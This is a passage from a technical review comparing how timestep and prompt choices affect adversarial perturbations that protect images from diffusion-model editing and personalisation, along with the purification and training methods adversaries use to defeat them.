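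Uniform AdvDM remained weak even with more iterations. In 40 iterations, it draws a timestep between 800 and 900 about four times. In 1,000 iterations, it does so about 100 times, more than the 40 in the narrow version, yet it reached only 173.77. (Elsewhere the paper gives this figure for 500 iterations, which would still mean about 50 draws.) A shortage of high timesteps therefore can't explain the weak result. Updates from the other timesteps apparently undo much of the progress, since the sign step lets each of them change every colour value by just as much.

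The narrow range doesn't work because it matches the timesteps of the edit, either. At a strength of 0.7, the sampler starts about 70% of the way up the noise schedule, near timestep 700, and works downwards, so the Stable Diffusion edits in this test never use timesteps 800 to 900. The protector's distribution P and the adversary's distribution Q therefore have no timestep in common, but the perturbation still works better than one averaged over a P that includes all of Q.

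This result is consistent with the guarantee that the best expectation-based perturbation is optimal on average over P. That guarantee applies to the noise-prediction loss, but the protector wants to spoil the finished picture. A perturbation may raise the loss at many timesteps without spoiling the picture. The perturbation found after 40 or 1,000 noisy updates may also be far from the optimum.

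Uniform AdvDM was more effective against other editors. It raised the FID by 17.9 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and by 49.6 on InstructPix2Pix, much more than on the model used to compute the perturbation. The narrow range raised the FID on InstructPix2Pix by only 8.6 points more than uniform AdvDM did. This editor receives the image's clean latent code at every step, so the added noise doesn't hide the perturbation. In inpainting with a version of Stable Diffusion made for that task, the FID was 108.04 without a perturbation, 145.78 with uniform AdvDM and 161.83 with the narrow range. The narrow range of high timesteps was more effective in all these editing tests, but uniform AdvDM was more effective when Chen and colleagues tried textual inversion.

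JPEG compression also weakens the advantage. At quality 75, the narrow-range perturbation gave an FID of 171.64 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the uniform one gave 165.40, both close to the 164.28 for unperturbed, uncompressed pictures.

### Why high timesteps may work better

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to smoothness, which should help a perturbation carry over according to their transferability bound. They used the norm of the loss gradient as a proxy, with a smaller norm indicating more smoothness. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, the norm fell as the timestep rose, and the highest timestep ranges also produced the most damaging perturbations.

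Part of this fall comes from the noising formula. The clean latent code enters zₜ with weight √ᾱₜ, so the chain rule multiplies the gradient by √ᾱₜ and the curvature by ᾱₜ. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, √ᾱₜ is about 0.95 at timestep 100 and 0.15 at timestep 850. Even if the network were equally sensitive to zₜ at every timestep, the loss would be much smoother as a function of the picture at high timesteps.

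High timesteps might instead work better because successive updates interfere less with each other. Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between loss gradients at pairs of timesteps, with a separate noise sample for each, and found that gradients within the same range of timesteps agreed more at higher timesteps.

To separate the two explanations, they shrank each range to a single timestep, so that gradients from different timesteps couldn't conflict. Timestep 1,000 alone still gave an FID of 195.62, far above the 169.13 for timestep 500. They concluded that similarity was not the main factor. But the attack still drew new noise at every iteration, and gradients for different noise samples may also agree more at timestep 1,000 than at 500, so the experiment doesn't rule out similarity as the main factor.

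An attack that used a single timestep beat one that averaged over all timesteps by almost 29 points. Averaging over timesteps 800 to 900 did 7 points better still, but that gain could come from the choice of timesteps as easily as from the averaging.

The pattern did not hold when Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The ten timestep ranges then gave similar results, with low timesteps slightly ahead in some tests. Against version 2.1 itself, uniform AdvDM scored 205.71 and the range from 800 to 900 scored 202.05. The same two attacks scored higher against version 2.1 when computed on version 1.4, at 213.68 and 251.58. A protector who knew the adversary would use version 2.1 would therefore have done better to compute the perturbation on version 1.4.

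Under the smoothness account, this happens because Stable Diffusion 2.1 has large gradients at every timestep. They shrink somewhat as the timestep rises but remain much larger than those of version 1.4, so no range of timesteps offers a smooth surrogate. Other factors can then decide the outcome. For example, the network tends to deal with fine detail at low timesteps, and a faint perturbation can change fine detail more easily. The problem seems to lie in the denoising network, because an attack on the encoder alone worked about as well whichever version it was made on.

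However, two models are weak evidence for a general rule, and these two differ in more than smoothness. For example, the standard release of Stable Diffusion 2.1 predicts a mixture of noise and image, so the noise-prediction loss measures something different unless the attack first converts the prediction to noise.

### Cancellation and unstable gradients

A paper from the 2025 IJCAI conference looks for the weakness in AdvDM's loss and in its random sampling. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Preventing Latent Diffusion Model-Based Image Mimicry via Angle Shifting and Ensemble Learning*, argue that the denoising network removes part of the perturbation along with the noise. Suppose the perturbation shifts the clean latent code by Δ. Up to a scale factor, one denoising step then produces

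zₜ + √ᾱₜ · Δ − kₜ · ε̂,

where zₜ is the noisy code of the unperturbed picture, ε̂ is the network's prediction for the perturbed one, and kₜ is a positive number that the noise schedule determines. Any part of ε̂ that points along Δ cancels some of the perturbation.

The squared-error loss can make this worse. An easy way to increase the error is to make ε̂ longer, which usually lengthens the cancelling part as well. In a test at timestep 100, the cancelling part grew as the attack proceeded, and what remained of the perturbation even shrank. Li and colleagues therefore maximise

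1 − cos(ε̂, ε),

which depends only on the direction of the prediction. With this loss, ε̂ did not grow and the remaining part of the perturbation did.

Their diagram of the effect leaves out √ᾱₜ and kₜ, though, so it exaggerates what a single step does. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, kₜ is only about 0.004 at timestep 100, so any substantial cancellation has to build up over many steps.

*DIA* (2025) reports a pattern that fits such a build-up. In its tests on editors that use DDIM, attacks generally weakened as the number of sampling steps rose from 20 to 50 and then to 1,000. *DIA* attributes this to each perturbed step mattering less when there are more of them, which leaves later steps room to repair the damage. But its own two attacks kept their strength even at 1,000 steps.

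Li and colleagues also identify unstable gradients as a problem. At timestep 700, ten noise samples gave ten visibly different gradients for the same picture. The gradients mostly looked like noise at low timesteps and contained more of the picture's details at high ones.

To steady the optimisation, Li and colleagues draw one noise sample per picture and keep it throughout. They also average gradients from five timesteps, taken from different parts of the range, before each update. They divide each gradient by its standard deviation so that large gradients don't dominate the average. Twenty updates need 100 gradients from the denoising network, as many as 100 iterations of AdvDM.

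They tested each change on 500 photographs of faces with Stable Diffusion 1.4, keeping all perturbations within 8/255. The results below are for SDEdit at a strength of 0.3, the highest strength they give measurements for.

| Method | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.138 | 22.95 |
| AdvDM | 0.416 | 84.71 |
| AdvDM with cosine loss | 0.427 | 86.98 |
| AdvDM with fixed noise | 0.429 | 94.36 |
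| AdvDM with cosine loss and fixed noise | 0.432 | 91.79 |
| AdvDM with all three changes | 0.439 | 99.46 |

The cosine loss accounts for little of the gain. By itself it raised the FID by 2.3 points, whereas fixing the noise raised it by 9.7. Adding the cosine loss to fixed noise lowered the FID and raised LPIPS slightly. Grouping the timesteps then added another 7.7 points of FID. The experiment therefore supports the unstable-gradient explanation better than the cancellation explanation. On paintings at the same strength, the complete method reached an FID of 120.72, compared with 111.63 for AdvDM.

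Fixing the noise helps, even though the adversary's sampler will draw its own and a perturbation optimised for one noise sample could overfit to it. With new noise at every iteration, each update follows a single, very noisy gradient, and 100 updates may be too few to average the noise out. Gu and colleagues also draw their noise once and reuse it, and they tested their perturbations on seeds that the optimisation had not used. *Make the Most of Everything* (2025) found a similar benefit from combining timesteps in an attack on fine-tuning. The loss fluctuated widely with one random timestep per update and rose steadily with gradients summed over several.

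AdvDM looks far stronger in these tests than in those of Chen and colleagues, where it barely raised the FID on the same model. The strength of the edit is a likely reason. At a strength of 0.3, the sampler starts near timestep 300, where the clean latent code has a weight of about 0.77 in the noisy one, compared with 0.29 near timestep 700. More of the perturbation therefore remains after noise is added. Li and colleagues also used different pictures and 100 iterations instead of 40. Their edits were close to reconstructions, so the results are weak evidence of how well AdvDM works against an adversary who wants to change what a photograph shows.

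Chen and colleagues recommend concentrating on a tenth of the timestep range, while Li and colleagues recommend covering all of it in every update. Both strategies beat AdvDM's random draws, but neither paper compares the two at the same edit strength. Someone protecting an image against heavy edits has better evidence for using high timesteps.

AdvDM needed too much memory to run on 512 × 512 images on the 12 GB graphics card that Li and colleagues tried. They solved this by computing the gradient in two stages, first from the loss to the latent code and then from the latent code to the pixels, so that the card never holds the gradients of the denoising network and the encoder together. The result is mathematically the same. Averaging over five timesteps then takes five passes through the denoising network but only one backward pass through the encoder.

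### Timesteps in newer attacks on editing

Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 use a chosen set of timesteps instead of drawing them at random from the whole range. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits*, sum the gradients over every timestep in their set before each update, with new noise for each timestep. Their loss combines the noise-prediction error with a term that steers cross-attention away from the parts of the picture that the prompt refers to. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (2025) also averages its loss over a chosen set. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026), which trains one perturbation for any picture, fixes the set at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, presumably counting sampler steps. All three methods also change the loss, so their overall scores don't isolate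 the effect of the timesteps.

Other methods concentrate on the start of generation, where the noise level is highest. DiffusionGuard does this for masked edits, and Gu and colleagues optimise from an early denoising state. One reason is that the model determines the coarse layout of a picture at high timesteps. Some software removes perturbations by adding a little noise to the image and denoising it again. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) states that an attack restricted to the low timesteps of that process cannot change the layout.

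The same work gives an example in which the ordinary training loss worked poorly against editing. It used a perturbation of up to 16/255, twice AdvDM's limit, and 100 iterations on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The artefacts were much weaker when an editor that needs no fine-tuning processed the picture. The example includes only pictures, not measurements, but it agrees with the weak results for uniform AdvDM on image variation.

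Many newer editors use flow matching, in which the noisy code lies on a straight line between the image and the noise:

zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε, with t between 0 and 1.

The network learns to predict the direction of that line, ε − z₀, instead of the noise alone. In *DeContext as Defense*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2025) attacked two such editors, FLUX Kontext and Step1X-Edit. FLUX Kontext generates the edit from noise and uses attention layers to draw information from the user's photograph. The photograph itself receives no noise, so t indicates how noisy the output is, not how detectable the perturbation is to the network.

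Shen and colleagues compared the loss gradients for the photograph with those for the output at each timestep to find out when the photograph matters most. The photograph's gradients dominated at high timesteps and the output's at low ones, so the researchers draw timesteps only from 980 to 1,000 on a scale of 1,000. Because the output is almost pure noise at these timesteps, the protector can use random noise in its place and doesn't need an example of the finished edit.

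Their reason for choosing high timesteps is nearly the opposite of Chen and colleagues' reason, which is that the picture's gradients are small there. The difference probably comes from how the picture enters the model. In image variation, high noise hides the picture and flattens the loss, whereas in FLUX Kontext the picture stays clean and the model uses it most in the first steps.

Each of the 800 iterations in *DeContext as Defense* also uses new noise and one of 60 prompts. The perturbation is optimised to reduce the share of attention passing from the output to the photograph, not to increase prediction error. On one set of celebrity faces, with a prompt outside the 60, a score for how closely the edited face resembled the original fell from 0.79 to 0.12. A perturbation that maximised the flow-matching loss, the counterpart of AdvDM's objective, lowered it only to 0.68. With the same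 prompt on Step1X-Edit, the attention-based perturbation lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.13.

Shen and colleagues obtained these results with a perturbation limit of 0.1, which is well above 8/255 on either of the usual pixel scales. Halving the limit raised the FLUX Kontext score from 0.12 to 0.36. They also varied which layers the attack targets, and the score ranged from 0.13 to 0.52. Neither experiment varied the range of timesteps, so the case for using 980 to 1,000 rests on the gradient measurements, which they made with a single sample prompt.

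## Timesteps when a model is fine-tuned on the protected image

An adversary who fine-tunes a model on the protected image can choose the timesteps directly, whereas in editing the strength of the edit determines which timesteps the image passes through. The training program draws a random timestep for each update, and the adversary can restrict the draw by changing one line of code. A protector who averages over all 1,000 timesteps therefore can't assume the adversary will train on all of them.

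### The perturbed image as training data

Each fine-tuning update adjusts the word vector or the weights to reduce the model's noise-prediction error. AdvDM perturbs the image to raise that error, but fine-tuning happens afterwards and can lower it again. The protection works only if the model lowers the error by learning something other than the true subject, such as the perturbation's texture.

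Raising the error is therefore not enough, as Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, found. They write the gradient that drives fine-tuning as

2 · Jᵀr, with r = ε̂ − ε,

where r is the error in the predicted noise and J describes how the prediction depends on the parameters being trained. At the start of training, r is the same whether the adversary trains a word vector or the whole network. AdvDM makes r longer in no particular direction. With a limit of 12/255, this approach raised the average length of r from 40.5 to 57.4, but a score for how well the fine-tuned model reproduced a face fell only from 0.41 to 0.35. (The score multiplies facial similarity by the share of generated portraits in which a detector finds a face.) Park and colleagues then pushed r in one fixed direction for all pictures, taken from the network's average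 error on a chosen target image. The length rose less, to 52.1, and the score fell to 0.07.

The proposed explanation is that errors teach the model a consistent bias only if they share a pattern across pictures. The direction of the errors also matters, since a fixed direction based on the target's latent code lowered the score only to 0.25. A perturbation may therefore raise the loss at a timestep without spoiling the training there.

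### High timesteps work worse here

Chen and colleagues also tested the perturbations from their ten timestep ranges on textual inversion, and the ranking of the ranges reversed. Perturbations from the highest ranges, which had damaged edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4 the most, damaged textual inversion the least. Their transferability bound can't explain this because it assumes a fixed target model, and fine-tuning changes the model.

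They instead used an explanation based on image frequencies from *SimAC* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2023). High frequencies carry fine detail such as skin texture, and low frequencies carry coarse structure such as the outline of a head. Wang and colleagues reconstructed images from noisy latent codes and compared them with the originals. The differences were mainly in fine detail at timesteps up to 100, and mainly in coarse structure between 700 and 800. A faint perturbation mostly alters fine detail, so by this explanation it has little influence on the network at high timesteps.

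The account fits the textual inversion results, but on its own it also implies that high-timestep perturbations are weak against editing. Chen and colleagues suggest that smoothness outweighs frequency in editing with version 1.4 but not with version 2.1. This explanation fits their results, but they proposed it after seeing those results.

The tasks also differ in whether errors carry over between timesteps, which may contribute. In the image-variation test, each edit ran through about 70 denoising steps, so small errors could build up. In training, every update starts from the original picture, so an error at one timestep doesn't affect the input at another.

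### Where the perturbation raises the loss

The most detailed measurements come from Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* They computed the noise-prediction loss of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 clean pictures and 1,000 pictures perturbed with AdvDM, at 21 evenly spaced timesteps.

On clean pictures, the loss fell steadily from its maximum at timestep 0 to almost zero at the highest timestep. At timestep 0 the input contains no noise, so the network has no information about the noise it must predict, and its best prediction is zero. At the highest timestep the input is almost pure noise, so the network can predict the noise by returning its input. In a simplified case where the numbers in the latent code are independent Gaussians with variance 1, the lowest achievable mean squared error is ᾱₜ. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, this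 is about 0.90 at timestep 100, 0.16 at timestep 600 and 0.02 at timestep 850.

AdvDM raised the loss at low and middle timesteps but left it unchanged at timestep 0 and at high timesteps. Similarly, after 1,000 updates of textual inversion, the gradient for the new word vector was largest at low to middle timesteps and close to zero at both ends of the range. Uniform sampling draws all timesteps equally often, but most of the perturbation's effect and most of the word vector's training signal come from the lower part of the range.

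Styborski and colleagues attribute both patterns to gradient size. They argue that gradients are tiny at high timesteps, so the optimisation builds the perturbation mainly from lower ones. But they ran AdvDM for 100 steps of 1/256, and each step used only the gradient's sign, not its size. About 40 of those steps would have fallen at timesteps of 600 or above, and these counted as much as the others unless a gradient was exactly zero.

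The loss at high timesteps could also have stayed unchanged because optimisation steps at lower timesteps undid the progress made at high ones, or because so little of the picture remains in the input at high timesteps that no perturbation within the limit can raise the loss much. Testing a perturbation optimised only for timesteps above 600 would help to separate these explanations, but Styborski and colleagues did not include one among the six kinds they tested.

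Gradient size matters more in the adversary's training. Common training algorithms such as Adam divide each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so a training step with an unusually small gradient changes the word vector less. If the adversary trains only on high timesteps, where gradients are small, that average shrinks and the updates return to their normal size. This may be why a model can still learn from those timesteps.

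### Training only on high timesteps

If the perturbation acts mainly at low and middle timesteps, an adversary can try to avoid it by not training there. Styborski and colleagues combined this restriction with two other measures and called the result Safe-Zone Training:

1. Compress every picture as a JPEG at quality 25. Before compression, the changes to the colour values cluster near the perturbation limit, and afterwards they form a bell curve around zero.
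2. Train only on timesteps of 500 and above.
3. Mask the loss so that only the object and a narrow margin around it count. On clean pictures, textual inversion mainly reduced the loss inside the object, but on perturbed pictures it reduced the loss inside and outside by the same proportion.

The tests used textual inversion on CustomConcept101, a collection of image sets, each showing one concept, with perturbations of up to 16/256. For each concept, 120 generated images were compared with the clean training images using features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network. A higher similarity score means that the protection failed. When the adversary restricted timesteps without using the full method, the threshold was 600.

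| Training pictures | Normal training | Timesteps ≥ 600 | JPEG | JPEG, timesteps ≥ 600 | JPEG, mask | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| AdvDM | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| AdvDM reversed, to lower the loss | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Encoder attack | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Attack on the full editing process | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
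| Average of all six attacks | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Against AdvDM, restricting the training timesteps was enough to recover about two fifths of the lost similarity. The full method raised the score to 0.45, almost the 0.46 from normal training on clean pictures. Protection that averages over all timesteps can therefore lose much of its effect when the adversary trains on only some of them.

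Averaged over all six attacks, however, the restriction raised similarity by only 0.01. It hardly helped against the encoder attack, which shifts the picture's latent code towards that of another image. This shift may still be visible at high timesteps, since the clean code has a weight of about 0.40 in the noisy code at timestep 600. The restriction made the adversary's results worse against the reversed version of AdvDM and the attack on the full editing process.

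Compression helped more, reaching 0.36 against AdvDM without any change to the training. Combining it with the mask gave 0.44, and restricting timesteps as well added only 0.01. The restriction is more useful to an adversary who has no mask. When combined with compression alone, it added 0.05 against AdvDM and 0.11 against the encoder attack, which it had barely affected without compression.

The appendices to *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) report results for different thresholds on a smaller set of ten objects. Raising the threshold from 600 to 700 increased similarity on AdvDM pictures from 0.21 to 0.28. On clean pictures, similarity fell from 0.44 to 0.39, and to 0.31 at a threshold of 900, so an adversary who avoids more of the perturbation also learns less about the object.

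In the same experiment, training on clean pictures gave a similarity of 0.46 when it used only the upper half of the timestep range, and 0.37 when it used only the lower half. This casts doubt on the claim in the appendices that all useful learning happens at low to middle timesteps because the gradients there are large. Large gradients evidently don't mean that the model is learning the object well. The poor result for low timesteps on clean pictures also weakens a second argument, in which Styborski and colleagues cite the poor results of low-timestep training on perturbed pictures as evidence that the perturbation is concentrated at those timesteps.

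The safe timesteps also depend on what the network predicts. A network that predicts the clean image instead of the noise has an easier task at low timesteps than at high ones, so its loss rises with the timestep instead of falling. Styborski and colleagues tested perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 against two forms of version 2.1. In the form that predicts noise, restricting timesteps raised similarity on AdvDM pictures from 0.10 to 0.20. In the form that predicts a mixture of noise and image, AdvDM had little effect, with similarity at 0.25 compared with 0.28 for clean pictures, and restricting timesteps left it at 0.24.

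For the same reason, results from noise-predicting models may not apply to flow-matching ones. The one test on a flow-matching model, a retrained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, favoured the adversary. Restricting timesteps raised similarity on AdvDM pictures from 0.03 to 0.18, close to the 0.21 for clean pictures under normal training. But that model learned even clean objects poorly, so the result is weak evidence about current generators.

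The perturbations' effect also depends on the training method. They were only moderately effective against LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of a word vector. Custom Diffusion trains a word vector and the cross-attention weights, and the perturbations had almost no effect on it when it used its standard cropping and rescaling. This step also masks part of the loss, and Styborski and colleagues think it works much like their own mask.

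### Choosing timesteps for the perturbation

A protector can also select timesteps, and SimAC does so automatically for each picture. Wang and colleagues had noticed that the pixel gradients became very small at high timesteps and sometimes vanished entirely. Their search starts with the whole range and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw five timesteps from the range that remains, and sum the absolute values of the pixel gradients at each.
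2. Delete the timestep with the smallest sum, along with its neighbours up to 20 steps away on either side.
3. Take a sign step on the picture, using the gradient from the timestep with the largest sum.

The search stops when at most 100 timesteps remain or after 50 rounds. The attack then draws its timesteps only from what is left.

Wang and colleagues also prove that deleting timesteps with zero gradients raises the average gradient size. Removing zeros from an average raises it almost by definition, so the proof doesn't show that the protection improves. A better argument for deleting timesteps with tiny gradients is that sign-based updates take a full-sized step however small the gradient is, and those steps can undo earlier progress.

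In their experiments, the search made protection more effective against normal fine-tuning. Anti-DreamBooth, the base method, alternates between fine-tuning a surrogate model and updating the perturbation, and 20 rounds with SimAC protected about as well as 50 without it. Adding SimAC to AdvDM raised the face-detection failure rate for all four prompts tested, by 2 to 39 percentage points. For one prompt, however, the faces that the detector found resembled the real person more than before, with a similarity of 0.45 instead of 0.32. SimAC also adds a term that disturbs the network's internal features, so these scores don't isolate the effect of choosing timesteps.

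SimAC is unlikely to protect against an adversary who trains only on high timesteps. It favours timesteps with large gradients, which are mostly the low timesteps this adversary skips. Wang and colleagues tested other prompts, model versions and fine-tuning methods, but not fine-tuning on a restricted range of timesteps.

Newer methods don't target this weakness directly either. The fine-tuning algorithm in *DLADiff* (2025) draws timesteps uniformly from 1 to 999, both when it trains its surrogate and when it updates the perturbation. Park and colleagues average their fixed-direction objective over timesteps. If their perturbation gives the errors at different timesteps a common direction, it might keep more of its effect than AdvDM's when the adversary restricts the range. This is a guess, because their robustness tests altered the protected pictures before training, not the timesteps used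 in training.

They did make progress against compression. They train a small diffusion model to produce perturbations, and they randomly compress, resize or add noise to the protected pictures during training. JPEG compression at quality 75 raised the face score for protected pictures from 0.07 to 0.12, compared with 0.42 for unprotected pictures compressed the same way. Safe-Zone Training uses quality 25, which discards much more detail, so the result doesn't show that their perturbation would survive it.

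Optimising for high timesteps as well may not solve the problem. Perturbations built only at high timesteps were the weakest against textual inversion in Chen and colleagues' tests, and spreading the updates over both ends of the range could weaken the effect at each. High-timestep perturbations might still work well against an adversary who trains only at high timesteps, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Styborski and colleagues tested that combination. Even if they did work, the adversary could train one model on each part of the range and keep the better one.

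### Cleaning the picture before training

An adversary can also try to remove the perturbation before training, which makes the protector's choice of timesteps matter less. DiffPure, an early method, adds noise to the picture and then denoises it. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* explains that this works because the noise makes clean and perturbed pictures harder to tell apart. GrIDPure replaces DiffPure's single long run with several shorter ones, which preserves the picture better.

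Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion*, developed UDAP, a purification method that doesn't depend on how the protector made the perturbation. It runs the DDIM sampler backwards, from the picture towards noise, and then forwards again to reconstruct the picture. Clean pictures came back almost unchanged, with an average error of 0.004. For three kinds of perturbed picture, the errors were 0.034, 0.056 and 0.669. UDAP adjusts the latent code until the reconstruction error falls to the level of clean pictures, then decodes the result. It uses an empty prompt throughout, so the person running it doesn't need to know the protector's prompt.

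UDAP was tested on faces by fine-tuning a model with DreamBooth on the purified pictures. The scores below measure how closely the generated faces resemble the real person. Training on clean pictures gave a score of 0.63.

| Perturbation | No purification | DiffPure | GrIDPure | UDAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID (encoder) | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Mist (encoder and denoising network) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
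| Anti-DreamBooth (denoising network) | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Anti-Diffusion (also tunes the prompt) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MetaCloak (built to withstand purification) | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

UDAP purification also helped with three other prompts. When models were trained on Anti-DreamBooth pictures, a detector found no face in 44% to 67% of the portraits they generated, compared with 7% to 11% when the pictures were purified first. UDAP also worked when it used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the protection had been made with version 2.1, and vice versa. Purification took about three seconds per picture on eight graphics cards.

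Zheng and colleagues offer a proof that any perturbation must cause a large reconstruction error, but it assumes that every successful perturbation noticeably changes the network's predictions, even near the highest timestep. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the unchanged loss that Styborski and colleagues measured there. The case for UDAP therefore depends on its results against five known attacks, none of which had been optimised against it.

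Other purification methods did much worse in Styborski and colleagues' tests. One that adds noise and then denoises raised similarity on AdvDM pictures only from 0.10 to 0.17. Another raised it to 0.23 but also lowered the score for clean pictures from 0.46 to 0.25.

Averaging over timesteps doesn't cover purification, which the adversary also chooses, so a protector has to include purified versions of the picture in the average too. MetaCloak, which optimises under random transformations, still lost most of its effect to UDAP. Park and colleagues include in their average only operations that take little compute, such as compression and resizing. When an adversary added noise to their protected pictures and ran them through an image upscaler, the face score rose to 0.41, the same as for unprotected pictures. They suggest including such upscalers when training their perturbation generator,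 but have not yet shown that this works.

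## Averaging over prompts when a model is personalised

An adversary who personalises a model, by fine-tuning it on a few pictures of one subject or style, uses two prompts. The first goes with the pictures during fine-tuning and is usually something like "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is a rare string that becomes the person's name. The second is used to generate new pictures with the fine-tuned model, for example "a photo of sks person wearing glasses". The protector knows neither prompt but needs one to compute the noise-prediction loss, so has to choose a third. The perturbation can affect the new pictures only through what the model learned under the first prompt.

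### Anti-DreamBooth and its single prompt

The best-known fixed-prompt method comes from Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*. Ideally, the protector would

maximise L(x, θ*) over all δ within the limit,

where θ* stands for the weights that DreamBooth produces from the perturbed pictures, and L is the noise-prediction loss on the clean ones. Solving this exactly would take a full fine-tuning run for every candidate perturbation. Le and colleagues approximate it by alternating between the model and the pictures:

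1. Copy the surrogate model and fine-tune the copy on other, unperturbed photos of the same person.
2. Update the perturbation with sign steps that raise the copy's loss on the protected photos.
3. Fine-tune the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed photos, and start again.

Step 3 keeps the surrogate close to the model the adversary will end up with. The method draws timesteps at random but always uses the prompt "a photo of sks person".

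Each person had four protected photos, with the perturbation limited to 0.05 (about 6 or 13 levels out of 255, depending on the pixel scale). The researchers fine-tuned a model with the protector's prompt, then generated 30 portraits with that prompt and 30 with a new one, "a dslr portrait of sks person". Each cell below gives the unprotected score followed by the protected one. Likeness is the similarity between the generated faces and the real person, as measured by a face-recognition network.

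| Photos and model | Face-detection failure, same prompt | Face-detection failure, new prompt | Likeness, same prompt | Likeness, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, SD 2.1 | 0.07 → 0.63 | 0.21 → 0.76 | 0.63 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.28 |
| VGGFace2, SD 1.4 | 0.05 → 0.80 | 0.08 → 0.17 | 0.46 → 0.18 | 0.43 → 0.28 |
| VGGFace2, SD 1.5 | 0.07 → 0.71 | 0.07 → 0.11 | 0.49 → 0.20 | 0.45 → 0.26 |
| CelebA-HQ, SD 2.1 | 0.10 → 0.31 | 0.26 → 0.34 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.44 → 0.39 |

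On VGGFace2 photos and Stable Diffusion 2.1, protection raised the failure rate by about 0.55 for both prompts. With the new prompt, the increase shrank from 0.75 to 0.09 on version 1.4 and from 0.64 to 0.04 on version 1.5. The drop in likeness carried over more consistently, with between half and two thirds of it remaining on all three versions. An adversary using version 1.5 with the new prompt would therefore get portraits that look like a face, but less like the intended person.

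Le and colleagues also let the adversary fine-tune with "a dslr portrait of sks person" while the protector kept "a photo of sks person". On version 2.1, the visible damage appeared mainly under the adversary's prompt, where the failure rate was 0.49, compared with 0.07 under the protector's prompt.

This suggests that some apparent failures to transfer come from fine-tuning itself. A model that learns a distorted face under one prompt may not reproduce the distortion under another, just as it may not reproduce the person's features. Likeness under the photo prompt was only 0.15, but the test did not include a model fine-tuned in the same way on unprotected images. The low score may mean only that the model had not learned to link the person with that prompt.

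Replacing "sks" with "t@t" in the adversary's prompts lowered the failure rate for the photo prompt from 0.63 to 0.34. Likeness hardly changed, falling from 0.33 to 0.30.

### A cross-test with two prompts

To find out how much the protector's choice of prompt matters, a researcher has to vary it too. *Anti-Diffusion* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) did so with the same two prompts, again on VGGFace2 photos, and generated 80 portraits per model using five seeds.

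| Perturbation | Failure, photo prompt | Failure, portrait prompt | Likeness, photo prompt | Likeness, portrait prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth, computed with the photo prompt | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, computed with the portrait prompt | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Anti-Diffusion | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

For Anti-DreamBooth, matching the protector's prompt to the test prompt raised the failure rate by 0.12 in one case and 0.03 in the other. Changing the test prompt from portrait to photo raised it by 0.23 and 0.08. On average, changing the test prompt had about twice the effect of matching the prompts.

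The transfer gap is 0.23 for the perturbation computed with the photo prompt and −0.08 for the one computed with the portrait prompt, which did better on the prompt it had not used. If only the photo-prompt perturbation had been tested, the whole 0.23 would have seemed to come from the unseen prompt. Matching the prompts had no benefit for likeness, since the perturbation computed with the portrait prompt gave the lower score on both prompts.

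However, two prompts with nearly the same meaning are a small sample. The table also lists only one prompt for the adversary, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuning prompt changed along with the test prompt.

Anti-Diffusion, the method in the last row, does not use a hand-written prompt. It starts from the embedding of an empty prompt, which is the array of numbers that the text encoder makes from the words, and repeats three stages:

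1. With the network frozen, adjust the embedding f to lower the mean of ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, f)‖², so that f describes the picture better.
2. With f fixed, update the perturbation to raise the same error and to push the cross-attention maps towards zero.
3. Fine-tune the network on the perturbed picture, as Anti-DreamBooth does.

This is still a fixed-setting attack within each round, because it uses only one embedding. But the failure rates for the two test prompts were almost equal, at 0.62 and 0.60. An embedding fitted to the picture may capture what all useful prompts for that picture have in common.

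The attention term in stage 2 could also explain the improvement, and the comparison does not separate the two changes. Against LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, Anti-Diffusion's advantage over Anti-DreamBooth nearly disappeared. Both methods had a failure rate of 0.21, and likeness was 0.35 for Anti-Diffusion and 0.37 for Anti-DreamBooth.

### Sampling prompts from a distribution

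Wan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Customized Diffusion Models*, replace the single prompt with an average. Their method, PAP, works directly with embeddings. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 an embedding c has 59,136 numbers. The protector supplies a reference prompt with embedding c₀ and then tries to

maximise the mean of L(x + δ, c), with c drawn from p(c | x, c₀), over all δ within the limit.

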